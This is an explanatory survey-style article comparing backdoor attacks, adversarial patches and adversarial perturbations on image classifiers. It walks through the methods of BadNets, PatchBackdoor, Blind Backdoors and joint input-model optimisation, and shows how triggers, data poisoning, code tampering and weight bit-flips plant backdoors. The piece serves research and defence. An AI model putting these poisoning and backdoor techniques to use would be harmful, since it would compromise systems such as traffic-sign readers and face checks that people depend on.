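# Backdoor attacks, adversarial patches and adversarial perturbations compared: model modification, choice of trigger and physical feasibility

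## Image classifiers, attackers and the terms of the comparison

Backdoor attacks, adversarial patches and adversarial perturbations are three ways of making an image-recognition model give a wrong answer that suits an attacker. They belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them. Early attacks on such systems targeted spam filters. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), two research groups independently worked out in 2013 how to compute misleading inputs for neural networks. The adversarial patch and the backdoor followed in 2017.

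Backdoor attacks, adversarial patches and adversarial perturbations can all produce the same visible error, such as a model reading a stop sign as a speed limit. They differ in what the attacker must obtain beforehand, how freely the attacker can choose the misleading pattern, and how well that pattern works when captured by a camera. *PatchBackdoor* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) summarizes these differences in a table of three yes/no questions.

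### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function that turns pixels into scores. In an example from a lecture in Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025), an image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a set of 3,072 numbers, which the classifier turns into 10 scores, one for each class it can report. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. Most models rescale the scores to add up to one, and researchers call the top rescaled score the model's "confidence". The term is a little misleading, since a model under attack can give a wrong answer with 99% confidence.

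A neural network calculates scores from pixels in a series of layers, using adjustable numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds constants, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the backdoor attack on image models, writes this as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers, and training sets the weights.

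Training requires images with correct labels and a loss, a number that grows as the model's scores depart from those labels. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* describes the loss as a function that "quantifies our unhappiness with the scores". Training searches for the weights that minimize the total loss over all the images. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners use a heuristic based on the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The training algorithm repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

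Many attacks compute gradients as training does, but with respect to the image's pixels instead of the model's weights. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss shows whether raising each pixel's intensity would increase or decrease the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes one of the simplest attacks this way. The attack uses the gradient to find the better direction for each pixel, then shifts all the pixels at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation, the standard routine for computing gradients during training, also computes this gradient efficiently. An attacker who has the model can therefore use standard tools.

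Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed and the model starts classifying new images. Before the model is used, a careful developer measures its accuracy on a validation set of labelled images that were not used in training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes backdoors as exploits that an attacker embeds at training time and later activates with a trigger, whereas evasion attacks act only while the model is in use. Perturbations and patches are evasion attacks. "Training time" is slightly too narrow for backdoors, because the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) also lists routes through software libraries and through tampering after deployment.

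### Three attacks on one stop sign

Take a car whose camera feeds a model that reads traffic signs, and an attacker who wants it to misread a stop sign.

An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change, usually spread over the whole image, that an attacker computes to make an unmodified model err. On the stop sign it would be faint noise that a person would probably overlook. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a picture of a panda so that a classifier labelled it a gibbon. No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, which for that model corresponded to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that in many cases it has essentially no effect.

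An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker computes to make an unmodified model err. It is confined to one region of the image, but its pixels can take any values. On the stop sign, it would be a garish printed sticker. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and a standard classifier labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed patch on the table and photographed it again, the classifier labelled the new photo "toaster" with 99% confidence.

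A backdoor attack makes a model behave normally except when a trigger is present. The trigger is the pattern, object or condition that produces the attacker's chosen error. On the stop sign, it could be a plain yellow sticker. Gu and colleagues tested this by training a sign-reading model on doctored images, then photographing a stop sign near their office with an ordinary Post-it note stuck to it. The model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

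The patch and the Post-it are both stickers, but only the Post-it attack alters the model. In the patch attack, the attacker designs the printed pixels to fool a model that is exactly as its developer left it. The Post-it is an ordinary one, and the attack relies entirely on changes to the model's weights, so an honestly trained model should still read the sign as a stop sign.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, counts patches as one form of adversarial perturbation. Gao and colleagues class the universal adversarial patch under adversarial examples (the general name for inputs altered to mislead a model) and shorten it to "UAP", which other authors use for the universal adversarial perturbation, a single perturbation computed to work on most images rather than one. Keeping patch and perturbation apart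 is useful in practice because the attacker works under different limits. An attacker making a perturbation may change every pixel, but only slightly, while one making a patch may change a single region in any way but must leave most of the picture alone.

Each attack can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack aims for a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "speed limit", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. For gradient-based attacks, the two differ little mathematically. The untargeted attacker changes the pixels to raise the loss on the correct label, and the targeted attacker changes them to lower the loss on the chosen label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), another survey, gives both versions.

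Some notation makes the comparison exact. Write f for the model, θ for its weights, x for an image, y for the correct label and y* for the attacker's target. Let f(x; θ) stand for the class with the highest score. A perturbation is δ, a patch is p and a trigger is t, and the sign ⊕ means "placed into the picture". The attacks then aim at the following:

- Perturbation: f(x + δ; θ) ≠ y, where no entry of δ is larger than a small limit ε.
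- Patch: f(x ⊕ p; θ) ≠ y.
- Backdoor: f(x; θ′) = y, and also f(x ⊕ t; θ′) = y*.

The first two lines give the untargeted version; the targeted version has "= y*" in place of "≠ y". θ′ denotes weights that differ from those honest training would have produced. Brown and colleagues use ŷ for the target class, but Yuan and colleagues use it for the correct label.

### What the attacker can see, change and photograph

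A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works internally. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of gray-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

Black-box attackers have two main options. With query access, they can send images to the model and study its outputs, which may be full scores or only the winning label. The recent methods that Vassilev and colleagues review typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. It often does, because models with different architectures and training images tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by computing a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth.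 They also pointed another company's phone app at a printed patch and saw some effect only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture.

Queries, transfer and full inspection are all forms of read access. Write access is the ability to change the model or what it learns from, and an attacker can have either kind of access without the other. Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who can read every weight of the victim model (the trained model under attack) but alter none of them. By contrast, an attacker who plants a backdoor through a shared software library may never see the training data or architecture of the models that the tampered code affects, according to Gao and colleagues.

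The remaining distinction is between digital and physical attacks. A digital attack edits the image file just before the model receives it. A physical attack changes the scene that the camera captures, so the pattern has to work despite variations in distance, angle and lighting, and despite colour changes from printing. *DPatch* (2018), a paper on attacking object detectors, argues that changing every pixel by a small amount tends not to be feasible against webcams and autonomous vehicles. That is too strong as a general rule, because Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed perturbed images still fooled classifiers under different lighting and orientations.

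It helps to know whether a published success rate comes from a digital or a physical test. *Adversarial Patch* plots success rates for patches inserted by computer at random positions in 400 test images for each patch size. It also demonstrates physical patches but reports no success rate for them.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Nearly every backdoor experiment measures two things. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the error the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

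Definitions of attack success rate vary enough to matter. Yuan and colleagues count every misclassified image that contains the trigger, whatever the wrong label. Their rate is therefore above zero even before an attack, because a model with 90% accuracy already gets one image in ten wrong. A sticker used as a trigger can also cause errors merely by covering part of the sign. Gu and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment where the attacker wanted a random wrong label. Yellow squares on the signs lowered an honestly trained model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored model's accuracy fell to 1.3% on such images, mostly but not entirely because of the backdoor.

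The success rate is the relevant measure for a perturbation or a patch. Neither changes the model, so the model's accuracy on untouched images stays the same.

A backdoor needs both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. A tampered model that labels every image "speed limit" has a 100% attack success rate on stop signs, but it would fail the first validation test. A model without a backdoor can have excellent clean accuracy and still be of no use to the attacker. In Gu and colleagues' account of the attack, the customer accepts a model only if its accuracy on the validation set reaches some threshold, so the attacker must meet that threshold and also get the wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. Validation will not reveal the backdoor as long as the held-out images do not contain the trigger, and the customer has no way of knowing what the trigger is.

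In the targeted experiment with the yellow square, the backdoored model classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed limits. Its clean accuracy averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for the model without a backdoor, so a customer who looked only at the average would have had no reason to suspect a problem. With a small picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy was 87.1%, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

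Improving one of the two numbers can also worsen the other. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that raising the proportion of doctored images in the training set made the backdoor more reliable but increased errors on clean images. An attacker has to balance the two, and a reader needs both figures to judge a reported backdoor.

These attacks are not limited to classifiers in the strict sense. The sign-reading model in *BadNets* is an object detector, which first proposes regions of the image and then labels them. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending against patches, lists patch attacks on detection and on semantic segmentation, where a model labels every part of a scene. Models that take both images and text can also be attacked, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work that attacks both kinds of input at once. A robot that steers using a learned model of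 camera images is exposed in the same ways, because someone trained the model's weights and someone else may be able to influence the pixels it receives.

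## The three-question table and the case for it

Yuan and colleagues compare PatchBackdoor, the attack they introduce, with three established attacks. They mark each attack true or false on three properties, and an attacker would prefer "true" on all three.

| Attack | No model modification | Arbitrary trigger | Physical-world feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attack | False | True | True |
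| Adversarial patch | True | False | True |
| Adversarial perturbation | True | False | False |
| PatchBackdoor | True | True | True |

Each of the older attacks has at least one "false" in the table. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any trigger and use it in a real scene, but must first change the model. A patch attacker leaves the model alone, but must print a computed pattern instead of choosing one. A perturbation attacker also depends on a computed pattern, which tends to be too faint for a camera to pick up. PatchBackdoor is an attempt to avoid all these drawbacks. The attacker fixes a printed pattern permanently in the camera's view, and the model errs only when a separate trigger of the attacker's choice also appears.

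Yuan and colleagues use "model modification" broadly, to cover inserting malicious samples into the training data as well as changing the model directly. A developer who trains a model in-house and never lets anyone else touch the weights can therefore still end up with a modified model if an attacker doctored some of the training images.

### Reasons for the marks

A backdoor attacker has to modify the model, which is a serious handicap. Yuan and colleagues say that most autonomous-driving companies collect and filter their own training data and do not outsource training, and that a finished model can be stored in read-only memory. As evidence that the trigger is arbitrary, they cite backdoors with triggers invisible to people and one with a single-pixel trigger. Gao and colleagues give a more everyday example, a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing black-framed glasses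 as an administrator.

Yuan and colleagues do not argue separately that backdoors are physically feasible, although the Post-it note in *BadNets* was already an example. Gao and colleagues give a general reason, which is that the attacker picks the trigger and therefore also controls how to turn a physical scene into a misleading input. They also describe backdoors as more robust than adversarial examples to changes in viewpoint and lighting.

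However, a single trigger may not earn both marks. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing backdoor attacks on detection transformers, a family of object detectors, partly because cameras have difficulty capturing their triggers, which are minimal perturbations. Cameras would have the same difficulty with invisible triggers like those Yuan and colleagues cite. The backdoor row is best read as a list of what attackers can achieve with a suitable trigger.

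An adversarial patch by definition involves no model modification, since the attacker changes only what the camera captures. Yuan and colleagues rule out an arbitrary trigger because the patch is usually "a special image generated by training". They call the original patch by Brown and colleagues "physically achievable", which matches the mark in the last column.

Other work gives fuller reasons for that mark. *TPatch* (2024) lists three advantages of patches over perturbations that alter individual pixels throughout an image: a patch can exist as a physical object, it can go anywhere in the camera's field of view, and it does not depend on one particular image, so it tolerates rotation and scaling. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) adds that stickers on road signs are fairly common, that people can still read the signs, and that nobody hurries to remove the stickers. *PBCAT* (2025) groups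 patches with adversarial textures, such as patterned clothing that deceives person detectors, as attacks that can work in the physical world.

Yuan and colleagues give no reasons for the marks in the perturbation row. The first two are easy to infer, since the attacker leaves the weights alone and the model's gradients determine the perturbation. There are two plausible reasons for the "false" under physical feasibility. Cameras may lose small changes, as the criticism in *DETOUR* suggests, and a perturbation computed for one image requires the attacker to know that image in advance. That is possible when editing a stored file, but an attacker waiting for a car to drive past does not know which frame its camera will capture.

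According to its inventors, PatchBackdoor gets its three marks because the attacker does not modify the model or its training data, can choose an object or a lighting condition as the trigger, and accounts for distortions from printing and photography when computing the patch.

### What the table was for

Yuan and colleagues designed the table to show a combination that, to their knowledge, nobody had achieved. They wanted to challenge the belief that a developer can easily avoid backdoors by protecting the model. Protecting the model is not enough if an attacker can get the same behaviour by sticking a sheet of paper to a wall.

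The choice of columns favours the new attack, PatchBackdoor, because it leaves out that attack's own requirements. The attacker needs to read the model's weights, and the camera's view has to include a surface that never changes, such as a wall or the bonnet of the car. If there were a column for whether an attack works without a fixed surface in view, PatchBackdoor would get a "false" and an ordinary adversarial patch would get a "true". This does not make any of the existing marks wrong, but it is a reason not to read the bottom row as the best attack in every respect.

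*TPatch*, like the work of Yuan and colleagues, aims for an attack that leaves the model unmodified and takes effect only on a signal. It argues that existing adversarial patches are easier to discover because they affect every passing vehicle, and it proposes a triggered patch that an attacker can use against one specific vehicle.

### Earlier versions of the three distinctions

Researchers had drawn all three distinctions by 2020, although in prose and for slightly different purposes. Gao and colleagues compare the backdoor with the universal adversarial patch, one pattern that works on many images. Because the two have similar effects, they suggest that a universal patch is in some sense a "ghost" backdoor, a weakness that exists even in a clean model. They also note that an attacker can choose any trigger for a backdoor, while a universal patch depends on the model, and that a backdoor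 trigger usually has a much higher success rate, especially when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. Yuan and colleagues' table includes the difference in choice of trigger but has no column for success rates.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, draw the contrast mathematically. In the notation introduced earlier, with ‖·‖ for the size of a change, their adversarial attacker solves this problem for each image x:

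- Minimize ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ; θ) ≠ f(x; θ).

Their backdoor attacker chooses new weights θ′ as well as a trigger, which they also write as δ:

- Minimize ‖θ′ − θ‖ + λ‖δ‖, subject to f(x; θ′) = f(x; θ) and f(x + δ; θ′) ≠ f(x; θ) for every x.

The number λ sets how much the trigger's size matters relative to the size of the change to the weights. The adversarial attacker is "passive" and must find a new δ for each image. The backdoor attacker can change the model but needs one δ that works on all images, and must preserve the model's outputs on clean images.

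Jin and colleagues also describe the difference geometrically. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. An adversarial attacker looks for the shortest route across a boundary, so the altered image ends up just on the other side. A backdoor attacker moves the boundary and then shifts every image by the same amount. That shift has to be large enough for all of them, so many end up well past the boundary.

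This account fits an image-specific perturbation but doesn't clearly cover a universal patch. The patch is the same for every image, like a backdoor trigger, but as with a perturbation, the attacker doesn't modify the model. A table that only asked whether the pattern is fixed across images would therefore group the patch with the backdoor. The "arbitrary trigger" column is useful because it separates the two by whether the attacker can choose the pattern.

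*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) considers the same trade-off from the attacker's side. It describes a backdoor whose trigger the attacker must add to the input as having the same effect as an adversarial patch, but under a "strictly inferior threat model", because the attacker must modify the model instead of merely observing it. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. On this view, such a backdoor is worth using only if the attacker benefits from being able to choose the trigger. One benefit is that real objects can serve as triggers, whereas physical adversarial examples involve artificially generated objects.

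### A linear example

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how the marks can arise. Suppose it has 100 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and calculates one score by multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

The model outputs "stop sign" if the score s is above 0 and "speed limit" otherwise. In a clean picture of a stop sign, 50 pixels have a weight of +0.1 and a value of 0.6, and the other 50 have a weight of −0.1 and a value of 0.4. The score is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, so the model correctly outputs "stop sign".

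A perturbation attacker can change every pixel, but by at most a small amount ε. The attacker lowers the score most by darkening each pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightening each pixel with a negative weight by ε. The weights' absolute values sum to 10, so the score falls by 10ε. With ε = 0.12, it falls by 1.2, from 1 to −0.2, and the model classifies the image as a speed limit sign.

A patch attacker may change only 20 pixels but can give them any values. *Minority Reports Defense* assumes this kind of attacker, who knows the model completely and can fill a small square with anything. Turning a positive-weight pixel black or a negative-weight pixel white lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Twenty such changes also bring the score to −0.2.

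Suppose the attacker prefers a plain grey sticker, with every pixel at 0.5, that covers 10 pixels of each kind. The score falls only to 0.8, and the model still classifies the image as a stop sign. A black or white sticker in the same place would do no better, because the positive and negative weights underneath cancel out. A black sticker covering only 20 positive-weight pixels would work, but the attacker would need to know where those pixels were, so the placement would still depend on the model's weights.

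A backdoor attacker can change the weights instead. If the picture has one more pixel in the corner, which is black in all normal pictures and has a weight of 0, the attacker can change that weight to −3. Clean scores stay the same, because a black pixel contributes −3 × 0 = 0, but turning the pixel white lowers the stop sign's score from 1.0 to −2.0. The attacker could have picked any pixel that is normally black. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* describes a similarly direct attack on real networks, which plants a backdoor by modifying a few of a classifier's parameters, without retraining, data or changes to the architecture.

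Finally, put a camera between the attacker and the model, and suppose that it halves every departure from the clean picture.

| Attack | Score in the digital image | Score through the camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perturbation of 0.12 on all 100 pixels | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Computed patch on 20 pixels | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Computed patch on 40 pixels | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Plain grey sticker on 20 pixels | 0.8 | 0.9 |
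| Backdoor with the corner pixel lit | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The perturbation and the smaller patch both fail when seen through the camera, while the backdoor has enough margin to still work. The patch attacker can recover by printing a larger patch. The perturbation attacker could also recover by changing each pixel by more than 0.2, but that would exceed the limit meant to keep the change hard to notice. Physical feasibility in this example therefore depends on how much each attacker may change, and a different limit could reverse a mark in the table.

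PatchBackdoor also has a rough counterpart here. A computed patch on 15 pixels lowers the score to 0.1, so the model still recognises the stop sign. If the plain grey sticker covers 20 other pixels as well, the score drops to −0.1 and the model misreads the sign. Neither pattern causes an error alone, and the attacker has not changed the weights. The attack is fragile, because a stop sign that started at 0.8 would be misread with the patch alone. In a deep network, the effects of patch and trigger need not add up, which gives an attacker more freedom to design the attack.

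The example uses a linear model, which has the same gradient for every image, so one perturbation works equally well on many pictures. But in a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, which is why Jin and colleagues treat perturbations as specific to their inputs.

### What a defender can check

The strongest case for the table is practical. Each column corresponds to something a defender can investigate without knowing who the attacker is.

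The model-modification column directs attention to who can alter the weights, the training data or the code. A company that controls all three can largely set aside ordinary backdoors, but one that downloads a trained model from a stranger still has to consider them.

Whether the trigger is arbitrary affects what the defender can look for. A defender who has the model can compute adversarial patches and test the model against them. Testing for a backdoor is much harder because, as Jin and colleagues point out, the trigger can have any size or pattern and the defender does not know which. The trigger could be an ordinary object such as black-framed glasses, and a guard told to watch for strange stickers would have no reason to stop the person wearing them.

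Physical feasibility determines which places need protection. If an attack works only on digital images, the defender can secure the connection between camera and model. If it still works when a camera captures it, anyone who can reach the scene is a potential attacker.

Yuan and colleagues mention airport cameras that check passengers' faces. If the operator of such a camera trains the model on trusted data, locks the weights and secures the connection to the camera, that deals with ordinary backdoors and perturbations, according to the table. Adversarial patches remain possible, but a passenger would have to carry a computed pattern. The PatchBackdoor row shows that the operator also has to inspect the wall behind the passengers. Without that row, the operator might conclude that no ordinary object could act as a trigger. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attacker would find such a background,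 which may be in a public space, much easier to alter than a model on a private device.

### Two difficulties

The paper's text and table appear to disagree about patches. Yuan and colleagues write that the adversarial patch "is not practical in the real world", yet they mark it as physically feasible in the table. Their reason is that a computed image limits the attacker's control over the trigger conditions, which is unrelated to printing or cameras. The most charitable reading is that "practical" means convenient for the attacker, so the complaint belongs under "arbitrary trigger". Still, a reader who relied on the quoted sentence alone would wrongly mark patches "false" for physical feasibility.

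The word "arbitrary" is harder to define, because it can refer to the trigger's appearance, its independence from the model or the attacker's control over when the error happens. A trigger can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not another. A patch attacker has little control over the pattern but can still decide when to stick it on the sign. A backdoor attacker can choose a plain yellow square, but may prefer to compute a trigger for the model under attack. Liu and colleagues report that existing attacks on detection transformers do this.

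## Rival accounts: one optimisation problem, or different kinds of access

An attacker can change a model's weights and also compute a trigger for it, much as one computes an adversarial patch. Yuan and colleagues' table separates these two steps. Some researchers conclude that all these attacks are versions of one optimisation problem. Others keep the attacks separate but classify them by what the attacker can access and at what stage of the model's life.

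### One problem with two limits

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, make the fullest case for a single problem. An attacker who wants a model to misread an image can change the image, the model or both. Pang and colleagues call the joint search "input model co-optimization". For each target image x₀, the attacker looks for an altered image x, together with weights θ, that bring the model's answer close to the attacker's label t:

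- Minimize the average of ℓ(x, t; θ) over the target images, subject to ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and D(θ, θ₀) ≤ δ.

Here ℓ is the loss measured against the attacker's label, θ₀ denotes the original weights, and ε limits the change to the image. In this formula, δ is a limit on side effects rather than a perturbation. D(θ, θ₀) is the average difference between the altered and original models' predictions on a reference set of images that the attacker does not want to affect.

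Familiar attacks appear when the attacker fixes some of these quantities:

- With δ = 0 and a single target image, only the image can change, and the result is an adversarial example.
- With ε = 0, only the model can change. This is a poisoning attack, which makes the model misread one or more untouched images.
- With one perturbation shared by all the target images and one fixed target label, the result is a backdoor.

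The adversarial patch fits easily into Pang and colleagues' framework, although they do not list it as a special case. When they apply their method to backdoors, they write the altered image as x₀ ⊙ (1 − m) + r ⊙ m, where r is the trigger, m is a mask that sets the trigger's opacity at each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If m is 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere, and the weights stay fixed, the search for r is a search for a patch. On this account, a patch and a computed backdoor trigger differ only in whether the attacker may also change the weights.

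δ limits the effects of a change to the model, not the change itself. In the linear example, the backdoor attacker gave a weight of −3 to a corner pixel that is black in all normal pictures. This changed the model but no clean score, so the attack satisfies δ = 0. The formula yields an ordinary adversarial example only if δ = 0 also means that the weights are unchanged.

### What the attacker trades

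Pang and colleagues describe three aims for an attacker. Efficacy means that the model gives the attacker's chosen label, fidelity means that the altered image still looks like the original, and specificity means that the attack does not affect other images. They argue that an attacker can achieve any two of these but not all three. An attacker who changes only the model keeps perfect fidelity but disturbs the model's answers on other images. Changing only the image leaves those answers intact, so specificity is perfect, but the image no longer matches the original exactly.

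Between these extremes the attacker can trade one aim against another, and Pang and colleagues measured this trade-off. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting the image and retraining the model. It first holds the model fixed and adjusts the image using the gradient of the loss. Then it holds the image fixed and retrains the model on the original training data mixed with copies of the altered image. The process usually converges in fewer than 20 rounds.

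They ran it on four image sets: CIFAR10, with small photographs in ten classes; a 20-class subset of the large ImageNet collection; ISIC, with photographs of skin lesions in seven disease classes; and GTSRB, with 43 kinds of traffic sign. For each set they drew 1,000 test images and gave each a random target label. An attack succeeded if the model's confidence in that label passed a threshold, 0.9 in the main comparison. They measured each loss relative to an attack that uses only one route. A fidelity loss of 1 is the change to the image that an adversarial attack needs when the model is untouched, and a specificity loss of 1 is the harm to other images that poisoning causes when the target image is untouched.

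On the traffic signs, allowing 5% of the usual change to the image cut the harm to other images by more than 48%. Conversely, on CIFAR10, accepting a tenth of the usual harm to other images reduced the necessary change to the image by 37%. Pang and colleagues call this exchange the leverage effect. (The sentence reporting the CIFAR10 result uses "specificity" for both quantities, evidently a slip.)

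The absolute gain is smaller on traffic signs, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points and leverage reduced that loss by about 0.13 points. Leverage helps the attacker more on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points.

A second effect, amplification, is that a joint attack gets further within fixed limits than either attack alone. On the skin lesion images, an adversarial attack limited to a fifth of its usual change to the image produced an average confidence of about 0.25 in the wrong diagnosis. Poisoning limited to a fifth of its usual side effects produced about 0.4, and the joint attack, under both limits, produced more than 0.8. Pang and colleagues call the two effects together "mutual reinforcement".

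The reinforcement also weakened defences aimed at only the image or only the model. Pang and colleagues retrained the poisoned models on correctly labelled adversarial examples, a standard defence against perturbations. On the skin-lesion model, ordinary adversarial examples then succeeded less than 40% of the time, while the joint attack succeeded close to 80% of the time with a maximum perturbation thirty times smaller. On the ImageNet subset, as the attacker relied more on changing the image and less on changing the model, the detection rate rose from 17% to 53% for a detector of suspicious images but fell from 63% to 44% for a detector of distorted models.

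Pang and colleagues explain leverage with a simplified geometric picture. Poisoning pushes the decision boundary out into a dome that just covers the target image, and every other image inside the dome also changes label. If the attacker first moves the target image part of the way towards the boundary, a lower dome can cover it. In many dimensions, lowering the dome slightly reduces its volume greatly, because the volume of a very shallow dome in d dimensions grows roughly as its height to the power (d + 1)/2. With d = 50, a dome 10% lower has only about 7% of the volume. The calculation assumes a flat original boundary, a spherical dome and evenly spread images, so it is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

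The experiments cover targeted, white-box attacks on image files, with no camera involved. The joint attacker needs access to both the model and the image, which Pang and colleagues acknowledge is a stronger threat model than either attack alone. It isn't surprising that the joint attacker does better with this extra access.

Pang and colleagues' backdoor experiment is a fairer comparison, because a backdoor attacker already needs to change both the input and the model. An earlier attack, TrojanNN, fixes the trigger's shape, computes its pixel values and then retrains the model. Pang and colleagues alternated between adjusting the trigger and the model. On traffic signs, with a trigger 0.4 times the image's width and a transparency of 0.7, their attack's success rate was 39 percentage points higher than TrojanNN's. On CIFAR10, with a smaller and more opaque trigger, the gap was 36 points.

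Two other papers support the idea of a single problem by treating weights much as other attacks treat pixels. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) reports that a very small average relative change to a trained model's weights is enough to plant a backdoor. Such a small change could be mistaken for a rounding error. For instance, storing a weight of 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision alters it by about 33%.

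*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who flips individual bits of a model's weights in memory. One formula covers both the choice of bits and the alteration of the image. Against an ImageNet classifier, the attacker needed 7.37 bit flips on average to make the model misclassify one chosen, unaltered image, and always succeeded. When the attacker could also add a computed trigger to images, 3.4 flips were enough to send 95.63% of the triggered images to the target label. The comparison is loose because the two attacks have different goals, but it is consistent with the leverage effect, in which freedom to alter the image reduces the number of changes needed to the model.

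### Is a backdoor just a worse patch?

If a patch and a backdoor solve the same problem, an attacker should prefer whichever requires less. By this reasoning, *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* calls the threat model of pixel-pattern backdoors "strictly inferior", because a backdoor attacker has to change both the model and the image or scene, while a patch attacker only has to change the image or scene.

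The paper finds the same similarity in Neural Cleanse, a well-known backdoor detector that searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model give every image the same label. This search amounts to computing the smallest adversarial patch. Anyone can compute a large patch for a classifier without a backdoor, so only an unusually small one counts as evidence of a backdoor.

The word "strictly" is too strong, because not everyone who can change a model can also read it. Whoever trains the model, as in Gu and colleagues' attack, can do both. But the attacker in *Blind Backdoors* plants malicious code in the part of a training program that computes the loss, and never sees the training data or the finished model. That attacker could not compute a patch from the model's gradients, and could only make one on a substitute model and hope that it transferred, so planting a backdoor may be easier.

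*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* answers the objection by arguing that backdoors can do things patches cannot. Their triggers can be much smaller than patches, down to a single pixel. Backdoors can also make the model perform a different task instead of always giving one wrong label, and some need no change to the input when the model is in use.

In some experiments, a backdoor switched the model to a different task. One model read two-digit handwritten numbers with 96% accuracy. One trigger made it add the two digits and another made it multiply them, so an image of 73 came out as 10 or as 21. With the triggers present, the model gave the intended sum or product about 95% of the time. Another model counted the faces in a photograph, but switched to identifying people when the attacker turned off a single pixel. It kept its 87% accuracy at counting and identified four chosen individuals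 with 62% accuracy. Adversarial examples can also make a model perform a new task, but according to the paper, the perturbation in the known case covers almost 90% of the image.

The main demonstration of attacks that need no change to the input uses text. A model that judged film reviews learned to label reviews containing the name "Ed Wood" as positive. The backdoor worked on 98% of such reviews, and overall accuracy stayed at 91%. Reviewers who had never heard of the attack would trigger it by mentioning the director. The paper gives a car of a rare colour as the equivalent for images.

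This last advantage, not having to visit the scene or alter the file, is the hardest for a patch to match, and any attacker might benefit from it. A single-pixel trigger is impressive in an image file, but its small size helps the attacker little in front of a camera. A secret second task is useful only to an attacker who wants more than a wrong label. An attacker who avoids visiting the scene or altering the file does give up control over timing, since the error happens whenever the chosen feature appears.

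### Sorting by access

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* also includes a table comparing the attacks, largely by what the attacker needs. The table separates adversarial examples made for one input from universal ones, and groups backdoors by how the attacker plants them.

| | Adversarial example for one input | Universal perturbation or patch | Backdoor by data poisoning | Backdoor by altering the model ("trojaning") | Blind backdoor through code |
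|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access to the model | Black-box, or none | Black-box | Change data | Change model | Change code |
| Attack modifies the model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access when the model is in use | Required | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Universal and small pattern | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complex behaviour | Limited | No | No | No | Yes |
| Known defences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

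The entry "none" applies only to untargeted attacks. The rows, like those in Yuan and colleagues' table, favour the attack that the paper introduces. The "no" under known defences also needs qualifying, because the same paper proposes one, a check on the sequence of computations that the training program performs.

The two tables agree about which attacks modify the model and differ on almost everything else. This one puts universal perturbations and patches in the same column because their attackers need the same access. It does not cover cameras, but it has a row for access when the model is in use. That row shows that someone who poisons a training set has to return later with the trigger, a weakness of ordinary backdoors that Yuan and colleagues do not mark.

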